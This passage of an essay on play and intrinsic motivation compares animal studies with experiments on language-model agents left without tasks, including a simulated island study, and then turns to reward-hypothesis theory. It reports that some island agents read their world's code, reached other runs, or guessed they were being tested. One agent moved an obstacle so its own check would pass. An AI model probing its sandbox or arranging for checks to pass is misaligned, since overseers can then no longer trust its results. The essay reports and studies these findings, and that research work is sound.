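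Even a real difference between models could come from any of several stages of their training. The natural control is to give the same prompt to one model at successive stages, from before it learned to follow instructions to the finished product. Companies rarely release early versions of their best models, but some open models would allow this test.

No wording would make the prompt neutral. A model given no instructions still has to continue from some input, and one trained on conversations will respond to an empty prompt in whatever way its training favours. It is therefore useful to test how much the behaviour changes with the wording.

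### One world, three instructions

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation that starts with 20 agents on a grid where food is scarce. Each agent lives for at most 100 steps. Agents can move, eat, reproduce, send messages, share or steal energy, and leave written notes that other agents can read and edit. All run on the same language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers varied a short passage at the end of the instructions and ran each version five times.

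In the minimal version, which resembles Szeider's prompt, agents read that they had no set goal and could choose their own, such as exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing, fighting, or uncovering the world's hidden mechanics. In the creative version, they read that they were driven by a desire to create and innovate. A third version left the passage out.

| Final passage | How long the population lasted, in steps | Notes per agent |
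|---|---|---|
| None | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Minimal | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Creative | 108 | 9.6 |

A passage of a few sentences that claimed to set no goal more than doubled the number of notes each agent wrote. If the researchers had run only the minimal version, they might have concluded that the agents had a spontaneous urge to write. But agents without the passage still wrote notes and built on earlier ones. Their longest chains of such notes averaged 152 links, compared with 175 for agents with the passage. The passage seems to have affected how much the agents wrote more than whether they wrote.

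The creative populations lasted barely longer than a single lifespan. Their agents made and revised notes but rarely looked for food, and they had about one birth for every 55 agents. The simulated forager whose reward for opening boxes was too large made the same kind of mistake when it left the food uneaten. In the creative populations, a paragraph of text was enough to cause it.

This is only a partial control, because even without the final passage, the researchers told each agent that it was an autonomous living being, that it would die if its energy ran out, and that it had to choose an action at every step. They also gave it personality traits, including a level of openness from conventional to curious. Five runs per version are too few to make the small difference in survival between the first two rows meaningful. Because every agent used the same model, the experiment can't show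 whether GPT-5 would respond to the passage as much as DeepSeek's model did.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* also found that an agent that invented its own tasks was sensitive to the wording of its prompt and tended to come up with the same tasks again.

### Two copies in conversation

A simpler way to let a model do what it wants is to connect it to a copy of itself. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, using short, open instructions such as "You have complete freedom". It described the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model.

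In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages standing for silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

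When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual phase. Much of the strangest behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the conversation having to continue, and the behaviour in Szeider's endless cycles may have the same cause.

Each copy reads what the other has just written and responds in a similar tone, so even a mild tendency could grow with every turn until the conversation becomes extreme. If, for illustration, each message were 10% more effusive than the last, the seventh would be less than twice as effusive as the first, but the thirtieth would be nearly 16 times as effusive.

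The open instructions can't be the whole explanation. In automated safety tests, the model had a specific task or role, and some of the roles were harmful. It still reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

Later models behave differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of part of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic ran 200 conversations for each of seven models with the same set-up. The most common main topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). *Section 7*, from the same set of summaries, reports that uncertainty was the most common topic for Mythos Preview (50%) and that 55% of that model's conversations ended in coherent "meta-loops" rather than in bliss or strings of emojis.

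The 35% for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier figure of 90 to 100%, because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic. The comparison between models is more useful. Anthropic used the same set-up for each model, and the main topic still differed, so training must account for much of the difference.

### Do they end up repeating themselves?

Some people claim that any language model left without new input will eventually start repeating itself. If so, its activity would be temporary, and ten cycles might be too few to see it end.

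*What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, a December 2025 blog post by Strix, an AI agent built on Claude, reports informal tests of this kind. In the first, GPT-4o-mini was invited to follow its curiosity and then ran for 30 rounds with no further input. It scored 47% on a measure of repetition and kept listing things it could explore without exploring any of them. Giving the model a persona with its own values and style reduced the score to 34%. But in a second test, it scored 47 to 49% with two other personas, so the benefit is doubtful.

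Strix also measured how closely each output matched the wording of the one before, on a scale where 1 is an exact repeat. A small Llama model reached 1.0. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 0.89, after settling into converting hours to minutes and minutes to seconds. Two larger Qwen models stayed around 0.25, one of them even without a persona or any other input. The Qwen results are enough to refute the general claim, at least over 30 rounds. Strix attributes the difference to the Qwen models' design, in which only part of the network handles each word, but they also differ from the others in size and training. The measure also doesn't detect when a model keeps repeating the same idea in new words.

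*TerraLingua* uses the same DeepSeek model that got stuck on unit conversions, and there it kept populations going for well over a thousand steps. The difference may be that the grid supplied something new at each step, such as food, neighbours, messages and threats, and that no agent lived beyond 100 steps. Even so, most of the notes were near copies of earlier ones. With the minimal instruction, only about 0.4% of notes scored as moderately or highly novel. Another language model scored them, and novelty gets harder to achieve as notes accumulate, but a population can evidently stay busy for a long time while producing very little that is new.

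Szeider's software rarely had to warn agents that their reflections had become too similar. His agents avoided repetition better than GPT-4o-mini did, but they were newer models, ran for a third as many rounds, and most had an operator to talk to. The conversations between copies of Opus 4 are closer to the tests without input, since neither copy could give the other any outside information. Their final exchanges of emojis and silence look a lot like repetition, though there may be more to them.

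### Habit, imitation or preference

The behaviour of these agents can be interpreted in at least three ways. The first is that they have a habit of producing things. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model with no task may invent one and complete it. This fits GPT-5 and o3 well. If the otters' juggling is misdirected feeding, then writing a program that nobody requested and that the model can't run may be the language-model equivalent.

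The second reading is that the agents imitate what people have written about machines in their position. Many stories describe an artificial mind that finds itself free and wonders what it is, and Szeider's prompt could almost be the opening of one. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation of his results. *TerraLingua* offers some support for this reading. Its agents were told that they were living beings with little time left, and they wrote notes such as "I will not be forgotten" and "Final breath: The journey was short." Reward for completing tasks seems unlikely to have taught them to write such notes.

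The agents may instead have stable preferences, meaning that they reliably choose some activities over others. Anthropic looked for preferences by giving Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and asking it to do whichever it preferred. It tended to pick tasks like "Do anything you like" over more specific ones, and 87% of harmful tasks ranked below doing nothing. The aversion to harmful tasks is strong evidence of a consistent preference. The preference for free choice is less clear, because the model also slightly preferred easy tasks, and "Do anything you like" is a very easy one.

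Those preferences changed in later models. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview on 3,600 tasks, reports that the model favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested did, and was the first to reliably prefer tasks with a lot of autonomy. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on a later system card, reports an even stronger preference for difficult tasks in Mythos 5.

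These readings can all be true at once. A tendency that came from training could still be a preference, just as rats like to play even though that liking evolved. But a habit, an imitation and a preference should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

To test for habit, an experimenter could tell the agents that the software will erase their notes after every cycle, and then erase them. An agent that values finished projects has a reason to do something else, or to pick projects that fit into one cycle. An agent acting out of habit should start another long project anyway. Comparing early and late stages of training would also help, because if habit drives the projects, they should become more common as the model gets more practice at completing tasks.

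If a model is imitating a character, its writing should change when the character in the prompt changes. A model with the same tools and freedom, but told it is a retired lighthouse keeper with a notebook, should write what a lighthouse keeper would write. If it still drifts towards algorithms or consciousness, the story about a free machine can't be the cause. Strix gives a first hint that the character matters, since different personas led the model to different philosophical topics. A more expensive test would be to train a model on text without any stories about artificial minds.

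An agent's preference should persist when the prompt is reworded, and the agent should be willing to give something up for it. An experimenter could require the agent to complete more and more dull chores before each free cycle, as in the test of how hard rats will work for play. If the agent kept doing the chores under many different prompts, the evidence that it prefers free cycles would be much stronger than it is now. The agent would also need the option to decline both the chores and the free cycle, since a model trained to be obliging may do chores just because they are offered.

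A later experiment in Szeider's slides suggests that we couldn't learn why the agents acted as they did just by asking them. Four models had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt, and each time they used a tool, they rated how unpleasant the situation was from 1 to 7. One tool claimed to reset their internal state but did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. Another tool that also did nothing, but claimed only to check the system, hardly changed the ratings. As Szeider points out, the reset tool may have changed something inside the models, as a placebo can in people, or it may only have changed what they wrote.

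## Coding agents left for thirty hours on a simulated island

Szeider's agents could do little except write. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave language models a body and a simulated island to explore, and left them there for thirty hours without a task.

The researchers built their agent, Eko, from a coding assistant, a program that lets a language model write and run commands on a computer. In the 13 main runs, the assistant was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. They left the assistant unchanged but connected it to a simulated world, gave it a folder of files to use as memory, and wrote software to keep it going. One file is a log of events, and another is for knowledge and techniques. The agent can also save its own notes and programs.

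Each session starts with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent ends its turn, the software sends the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, the software clears the conversation and returns everything on the island to its original position. Only the files carry over, so the agent begins the next hour by reading what it wrote earlier.

The island is about 110 metres across, according to the project's website, *Is this Machine Playing?*. It has flat-topped hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The highest point, the Spire, is too tall to reach with a simple jump from the platform below. Eko can move, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. It receives a list of every object's name, position, size, shape and colour, but no pictures. The researchers made new cubes appear when the rock lands hard enough, to see whether agents would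 discover this. There is no score, and an agent that walks off the edge reappears at the starting point.

In early trials, some agents read the program that defines the island, or came across other runs and interacted with them. Others worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing about what it might be testing. The researchers then restricted each agent to its own island and files.

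### Thirteen histories from one starting point

Twelve of the 13 agents learned to jump onto the hills. Eight reached the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30, and four built a column of at least ten cubes. Agents also made pictures on the ground, invented sports and measured how things move.

Agent 9 tried many different activities. In hour 4 it spelled its name with 31 cubes. In hour 5 it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial. The next reset restored the ring, which the agent later used as a basketball hoop. It also set up ten cubes as bowling pins and threw the rock at them. From hour 15 it mostly laid out patterns on the ground, including several constellations. Sometimes it did nothing. After finishing a spiral galaxy, it wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and it replied with a single dot to each of the next few prompts to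 continue.

Agent 12 never stood on a hill. It concluded early on that a jump lifted it by only about two centimetres, marked this as "verified" in its memory, and later added a warning not to waste time on climbing. In each of 25 consecutive sessions it made pictures instead, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat.

These two agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, and every run began from the same files and the same island. The apparent difference in their temperaments must have started with chance differences in what the model wrote or when it acted. The memory files then preserved those differences, since each session began with the conclusions of the earlier ones. In agent 12's case, a single wrong note accounts for much of what looks like a taste for drawing.

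### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues identify four patterns in this activity that theorists associate with play.

The agents made up unnecessary rules. Agent 1, for example, built a monument that it named "Cathedral", surrounded it with eight cubes, and tried to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground.

The agents also returned to old activities in new forms. In hour 6, agent 1 started a game of throwing a cube up and catching it. By hour 28, the game had grown into a routine with a cube, the rock and the ring in the air at once.

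Make-believe was common too. Agent 10 arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00 real time, stood at the four o'clock position as the hour hand.

The last signature is that agents pursued goals for their own sake, without becoming too attached to them. The researchers' main example is a juggling record. Agent 10's program reported that it had juggled two cubes for fifty cycles in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It cancelled the record, added a pause between throws and completed ten genuine cycles in 30.7 seconds.

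This is a good example of an activity with no further purpose, but the agent was committed to its goal, since it redid it all under stricter rules. 24tv.ua's *ШІ лишили на віртуальному острові без завдань і правил*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, gives a better example of an agent willing to change its goal. Agent 3 tried to build a tower, which collapsed. Instead of rebuilding it, the agent made the rubble into an artwork named after pride.

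### A language model as the judge

The transcripts covered hundreds of hours and were too long to read easily, so the researchers used a language model to find the episodes of play. It found 682 in 23 runs. The 13 runs with Opus 4.7 averaged 38 episodes each, compared with 15 for the five runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22 for the five with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

The judge's instructions were strict in that they required an episode to involve action on the island, not just playful writing, and allowed the judge to find no episodes. But an episode needed only one of the four signatures, and a new goal the agent set itself counted as a self-made rule. An agent with no task has to set its own goals to do anything organised, so almost any new project could qualify.

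One of the GPT-5.5 agents placed four cubes as markers near the northern, southern, eastern and western ends of the island. Each reset put them back in the central pile, and for 29 sessions in a row the agent carried them out again, walking roughly 400 metres each time. It also wrote programs to check that the markers were in place. When one check failed because a loose cube was in the way, the agent moved the cube so that the check would pass. The judge called the routine a "restoration rite" and credited it with self-made rules, variation and make-believe. To me it looks at least as much like a programmer keeping tests passing, which is close to what coding models learn to do in training.

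In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored the first ten hours of runs with three Claude models, without being told which model was in each run. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on each signature, and Sonnet 4.5 scored in between. However, an agent's score was the sum over all its episodes, so an agent with more episodes would score higher even if each episode was no more playful.

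The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents took up a much narrower range of activities than the Opus agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground, and only one of these ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or editing files. Some of the difference may come from the coding assistants, because each model ran in a different one with its own built-in instructions. A Claude model also labelled the activities, and it may more readily recognise the kinds of project a Claude model would choose. Having people rate a sample of the same episodes would show how reliable these numbers are.

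### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each of the 13 Opus agents four tasks, allowing one hour per task on a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with 13 others that were identical except for their empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
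| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. Together with the results on the Spire, this is reasonably good evidence that the agents learned something useful.

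The first task depends heavily on knowing that throwing the rock produces more cubes, because twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five. Almost all of the experienced agents had discovered this. One agent without experience discovered it during the test. It built two towers, decided that it had met the goal, and only then started trying other things on the island. When it put the rock down, it noticed an extra cube. It then threw the rock repeatedly and built at least three more towers.

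The comparison doesn't show that play teaches more than practice, because no group spent thirty hours practising assigned tasks. Direct training may well be faster for a single known task, as it was in Craftax. The agents had also been building towers and climbing the Spire of their own accord, so the tests resembled their play.

### Erasing single memories

The model's parameters never changed, so anything the agents had learned had to be in their files. Cloos and colleagues could therefore test the effect of a piece of knowledge directly. They deleted every mention of it from an agent's memory, then ran the edited and unedited versions five times each on all four tasks.

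Agent 2 built an average of six towers with its memory intact, but only two after the researchers deleted what it knew about throwing the rock. Its scores on the other tasks didn't change, so the deletion hadn't damaged its memory in general.

The files could also contain false beliefs. Agent 7, one of the worst tower builders in the experienced group, had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them into position instead. When the researchers deleted this belief, its tallest tower became significantly taller. False beliefs may also be why two experienced agents built towers of only four cubes, shorter than any built by an agent with no experience.

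Under the memory template, agents are supposed to correct a belief as soon as they disprove it, but an agent that avoids an action has no chance to disprove its beliefs about that action. Agent 12, for example, stopped trying to jump onto hills because of its own warning.

The researchers picked the three agents used in these tests, and the five repetitions all started from the same memory. The tests show clearly that these notes affected these agents' performance, but not how often notes typically help or harm.

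### A throw that the designers hadn't planned

Throwing a cube onto the Spire is hard because the top is at a height of 20, and a cube thrown straight up from the ground reaches only 19.55. Six of the 13 agents discovered that a cube thrown mid-jump goes much higher.

Agent 1 predicted that a cube thrown during a jump would reach about 26, but it reached 32.24. The agent suspected that the cube was picking up some of the agent's upward speed. But a jumping agent also lets go from higher up, which would add height by itself. To separate the two explanations, the agent threw a cube while falling. It still let go from above its standing height, but its own movement now worked against the throw. The cube reached only 16.27, lower than from a standing throw, which supported the agent's suspicion.

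The program for the island confirms it. A thrown object leaves with the velocity

v = s**d** + 6**u** + 0.35**b**

where s is the throwing speed, up to 10 metres a second, **d** is the direction of the throw, **u** points straight up and **b** is the velocity of the agent's body. A standing agent that throws straight up at full speed launches a cube at 10 + 6 = 16 metres a second. If the agent is rising at 10 metres a second, the cube leaves at 19.5, and if it is falling at 10, the cube leaves at 12.5. The height a cube gains depends on the square of its launch speed, so it rises about 1.5 times as far from the rising agent as from the standing one, and about 0.6 times as far from the falling one.

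After the researchers deleted this technique from agent 1's memory, the agent took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the task that allowed climbing, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them.

The designers didn't know about the technique, but only because they had overlooked part of their own software. They had asked another coding assistant, Codex, to write the program for the island, and it added the 0.35**b** term without being asked to. The agents still made a real discovery, because they couldn't see the program and no text in their training data could have told them about the technique.

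The agents' reasoning wasn't always this good. One agent decided that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic. The simulation doesn't model aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements that weren't comparable.

### How spontaneous was it?

As in Szeider's experiment, the prompt was far from neutral. The main runs included a file called SOUL.md, which told Eko that it was naturally curious, got bored easily, and loved exploring and learning new things. Cloos and colleagues describe the agents as having only a minimal instruction with no specific task or activity, but they write in a caption that they asked the agent "to be curious and to explore", which is closer to what the agents read.

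To find out how much this mattered, the researchers ran five more Opus agents without the file and cut the rest of the prompt they had added to little more than where to find the agent's folder and how to connect to the island. After thirty hours, the memory files of these agents showed no clear difference in the range of activities. This control, the most important in the study, makes it unlikely that the agents built towers and invented sports only because a file called them curious.

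The comparison doesn't show how playful the agents would have been without the file. It checks only which activities from a fixed list appear in an agent's memory, so an agent that bowled once counts the same as one that bowled every day. The judge searched 23 runs for play, but not these five, so we don't know whether the judge would have found as many self-made rules or as much make-believe in them.

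The researchers also left in place the message telling the agents to continue with whatever they wanted to do, and the template for their memory of knowledge and techniques. The template suggests recording hypotheses along with what would confirm or refute each one, which makes an agent more likely to run experiments. Replacing the template with a blank page would be an easy way to measure this effect.

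Some of the curiosity was probably in the model already. Anthropic has trained its models to have traits such as curiosity since Claude 3, and according to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's written description of the character it wants for Claude directly shapes the model's behaviour. Removing SOUL.md takes away a reminder to be curious but doesn't undo that training. The results are consistent with a model that explores by default because its developers trained it to be curious.

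In longer sessions, the agents also became less active after a few hours and often got stuck doing nothing. Hourly resets reduced this problem, so the thirty hours were run as thirty separate one-hour sessions, each with a fresh conversation and all the toys back in place. An animal that gets bored with its toys can return to them another day without having its short-term memory erased.

### Is it play?

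Burghardt's criteria are a stricter test than the four signatures because a behaviour has to meet all five. Eko clearly repeats its activities without a rigid form, though partly because the resets clear away its work every hour. It also meets the requirements that play does nothing for survival and that the player is well fed and safe, but only trivially, because Eko has no needs and can't be hurt. Tidying its files would meet them equally well.

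It is harder to say whether Eko's activities differ from their serious versions. A kitten's pounce on a toy resembles its later hunting, but Eko's bowling resembles human bowling, which is already a game. A coding model's serious work is writing programs, testing them and keeping records, and the agents did a lot of this on the island in much the usual way.

The remaining requirement is that play be voluntary, pleasurable or done for its own sake. Judged by behaviour alone, the agents meet it, because nobody assigned the activities and many of them led to nothing else. The agents' expressions of delight add very little evidence, because SOUL.md encouraged strong opinions and natural wit and explicitly allowed swearing. The researchers also didn't test whether an agent would give anything up to continue a game, in the way that rats will press a lever for access to a playmate.

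UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* reports that the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour. She thinks the models may be playing, but that the paper doesn't show it. According to 24tv.ua, Daniela Rus, one of the researchers, thinks the experiment did demonstrate play, which she describes as behaviour that seeks novelty and satisfies curiosity. That definition is broad enough to include the behaviour of the Atari agents that were rewarded for prediction errors.

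Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't fully explain the agents' play, because the island was new to them and they learned things there that improved their later performance. This is right about the agents' knowledge, since no text could have contained the route up the Spire or the effect of throwing during a jump, but the agents may still have been imitating what people have written about play.

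But the reply is much weaker on why the agents did these things at all. Basketball, constellations, memorials and clock faces are all familiar from human writing. A model that imitates a curious person on an unfamiliar island also has to look around and try things, and it will make real discoveries if it does this well. We should therefore expect learning from a good imitation as well as from an agent that explores for some other reason. Text about play, together with training to be curious and to finish projects, could be enough to explain the choice of activities, while the details of what the agents learned had to come from the island.

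The island's objects have suggestive names, such as Spire, Peak and Ring, and the word "Spire" may already suggest a story about climbing. A simple experiment could help show how much the agents rely on such familiar stories. The researchers could replace the names with numbers and the ring with a shape that no human game uses. If the agents still invented rules and varied them, but their games no longer resembled any that people play, it would be much less likely that they were imitating particular human games.

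## What the cases share and whether a fixed reward function explains them

The coding agents on the island and the monkeys with their puzzles both stayed active without external reward, but the causes may have been very different. Saying that reward explains such activity can mean that some reward function describes the behaviour, that a fixed signal shapes it, or that the agent aims at the signal. The last column of the table gives the strongest of these claims that the evidence supports.

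| Case | Who set the objective | What sustains the activity | What stops it | What competence it leaves | Role of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys and students with puzzles | Nobody, in the unpaid groups | Probably a built-in reward for solving or handling things | Not tested in monkeys; in people, ending a payment tends to reduce it | Opening the puzzle | Shapes it, on indirect evidence |
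| Mice in an empty arena | Nobody | Dopamine bursts of unknown origin | Not tested | None measured | Shapes it, though the rule may not be fixed |
| Young animals at play | Nobody | In rats, play is itself rewarding | Fear; in rats, recent company weakens it | Disputed | Shapes it, at least in rats |
| Forager with boxes | Researchers, by search | A reward for opening boxes | Nothing | Reaching and opening boxes before there is food | Shapes it, by design |
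| Curious game-players | Researchers | Errors in prediction | Learning to predict what happens | Playing some games well | Shapes it, by design |
| Variety-seeking agents | Researchers | Unpredictability of their own actions | Death | Walking and jumping, in a simulated robot | Shapes it, by design, if reward may depend on the policy |
| Language models without a task | Nobody in the session; developers trained the model | No reward while in use | A way to end the conversation, when they had one | None measured | Describes it |
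| Coding agents on an island | Nobody in the session; developers trained the model | No reward while in use | Long sessions without a reset | Building towers, reaching the Spire | Describes it |

A fixed reward function explains the behavior of the forager and the game-players well, but only because researchers built those agents around one. There is good evidence that internal signals shape what mice and rats do, but nobody has found the rule that produces a mouse's dopamine bursts or makes play rewarding to a rat, so nobody can say whether that rule stays the same for life.

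A fixed reward function explains the language models' behavior least well, because no reward shapes that behavior while the models are in use. A fixed reward function used in training might explain how a model got a habit of starting projects, but we would need to know the trained model, its prompt and its memory files to predict what it will do on the island.

None of the cases is good evidence that an agent aims at its reward signal. The bird that hunted worms comes closest, because it planned with a model of the world and chose the actions it expected to bring the most reward. But researchers programmed it to do that, so its behavior isn't evidence about whether animals do the same.

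### Exploring as a means to reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues make the most ambitious case for reward in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel, for example, doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because the single goal of avoiding hunger already requires it to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff about where they are so that other squirrels don't steal them.

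"Reward is enough" argues that almost any reward would produce intelligence in a rich enough world. An agent that gets a point for every round pebble might have to study the tides, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles. The paper's main real example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. It discovered new opening sequences without any specific reward for finding them.

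The same reasoning applies to exploration. Suppose an agent can choose between two options on each turn. It knows that the first gives a reward of 0.5. It has never tried the second, which is equally likely to give 0.9 every time or 0 every time.

With one turn left, the unknown option yields 0.45 on average, so the agent should take the known option, which yields 0.5. With ten turns left, it should try the unknown option once. If that yields 0.9, the agent stays with it and gets a total of 9. If it yields nothing, the agent returns to the known option and gets 4.5 from the remaining nine turns. The average is 6.75, compared with 5 for never exploring.

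The difference comes from the value of information, which is the extra reward the agent can expect later because of what it learns now. Trying the unknown option costs the agent 0.05 on the first turn. On every later turn, an agent that knows the answer earns an average of 0.7 instead of 0.5. With n turns left, the gain from exploring is therefore

0.2(n − 1) − 0.05

This is already positive when n is 2. With ten turns, exploring is worthwhile even if the unknown option has only a 12% chance of being the good one. The agent explores even though it has no curiosity and gets no reward for trying something new.

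This argument could explain much animal exploration, including a well-fed rat's interest in an unfamiliar maze. But it assumes that the agent can work out what it might learn, how it would act on each possible finding, and how long it has left to benefit. In a large world that calculation quickly becomes too big to carry out, so a limited learner may need a reward for exploring, as the worm-hunting bird did.

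Silver and colleagues allow for this, noting that an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal. They cite work on evolved reward functions by Satinder Singh, who is also an author of their paper, and his colleagues. So reproductive success might be enough to explain why animals explore, even if an animal's own reward function makes exploring rewarding in itself. *Reward is enough* could be right whether a rat explores to find food or for the sake of exploring.

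### Where the predictions differ

To find out whether the rat explores to get reward or for its own sake, we need situations in which the two lead to different behaviour. The table compares four accounts of why an agent stays active.

| Situation | Exploring as a means to other reward | Built-in curiosity | Built-in urge to play | Seeking variety of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is something to learn, but no chance to use it | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
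| There is nothing left to learn | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The agent has just been confined | Increases only if things may have changed | May increase | May increase | Returns to its usual level |

The value of information depends on what an agent doesn't know and what it could still do with the answer, not on how long ago it last explored. After a day in a bare cage, a rat has no more to learn about an unchanged maze than it had before. If the maze may have changed in the meantime, there is more to find out, and even a rat that explores purely as a means to other ends should explore more.

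A built-in drive doesn't necessarily rebound after deprivation. The forager's reward for opening a box is the same however long it has been since it last opened one. A variety-seeking agent considers only future variety, so past confinement makes no difference to it unless its body or surroundings have changed.

The surge in young rats' play after isolation therefore fits a built-in drive best. It is less clear that such a drive explains why the monkeys pressed a lever more often after longer periods in the dark, because more could have happened in the room while they couldn't see it.

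An old animal has little time left to use what it learns, so it should do less of anything that is useful only for learning. The old otters' frequent juggling doesn't fit this prediction, though the park where they all lived may partly explain it.

Persistence alone is weak evidence against the view that animals explore as a means to other rewards. An animal can't know that it is on its last turn, and one that has learned to explore where exploring leads to reward may keep doing so where it doesn't. Hull's followers would call this secondary reward. A convincing test would give an animal long experience of useless information, then see whether it would still give something up to get more.

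*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* cites an experiment of this kind, in which monkeys gave up rewards to get information that brought no reward. To see why this is surprising, suppose a monkey will receive either 0.9 units of juice or none, with equal chance, whatever it does. It can give up 0.1 units to find out now which it will be. The information can't help it get more juice, so a monkey that makes this trade ends up 0.1 units worse off.

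Ordinary learning from prediction errors doesn't make the news attractive either. Before the news, the monkey expects an average reward of 0.45. Good news raises that prediction by 0.45 and bad news lowers it by the same amount, so the errors cancel out.

The simplest explanation is that the monkeys find information rewarding in itself. They might instead enjoy looking forward to the juice when they know it is coming, and think about something else when they know it isn't. An experimenter could test this by letting monkeys give up some of their drink to learn which of two equally good drinks is coming. A monkey that wants information should still make the trade, but one that only enjoys good news has no reason to.

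Both explanations are compatible with a reward-based account. A reward function that counts only juice can't explain why the monkeys give up juice, but one that also counts information or pleasant anticipation easily can, and it could stay fixed for life.

### Which goals can a reward express?

Reward may seem able to explain anything if we can always add another item to the reward function. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed a similar idea, the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward. The hypothesis is about which goals we can write as rewards, whereas *Reward is enough* is about which abilities an agent will develop while pursuing a reward.

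Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent has observed and done. The ranking also covers gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest step can express the goal if the ranking meets five conditions:

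1. Completeness: given any two histories, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: an agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting chocolate instead.
4. Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
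5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking with the first four properties can be written as a utility, a number u(h) for each history h, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher utility on average. Bowling and colleagues added temporal indifference and proved that the utility then splits up into rewards:

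u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a single step, h is the history that follows it, and γ is a discount factor that can vary from step to step. The converse also holds, so no reward of this kind can express a goal that breaks any of the five conditions.

People have goals that violate the completeness axiom. For example, someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy, yet not be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude such goals. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues, also rejects the idea that a single number is sufficient.

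Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on a second quantity can violate independence. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of death at or below 1%. A risky field offers 5 units of food with a 2% risk, and a safe field offers 3 units with none. The forager must choose the safe field. Now suppose a storm will keep it at home half the time, with no food and no risk, whichever field it has picked. The risky field now yields an average of 2.5 units at a 1% risk, which is allowed, and the safe field yields 1.5 units. The forager switches to the risky field, although the storm affects both choices equally.

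*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express goals with several objectives, goals that involve an attitude to risk, and goals that depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. Empowerment is a goal of this last kind, because the agent is rewarded for having influence whether or not it uses that influence.

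For exploration, the most important of the five conditions is temporal indifference, because a simple wish for variety can violate it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no reward based only on states and actions can express certain tasks. One such task, with two states and two actions, is to take a different action in each state.

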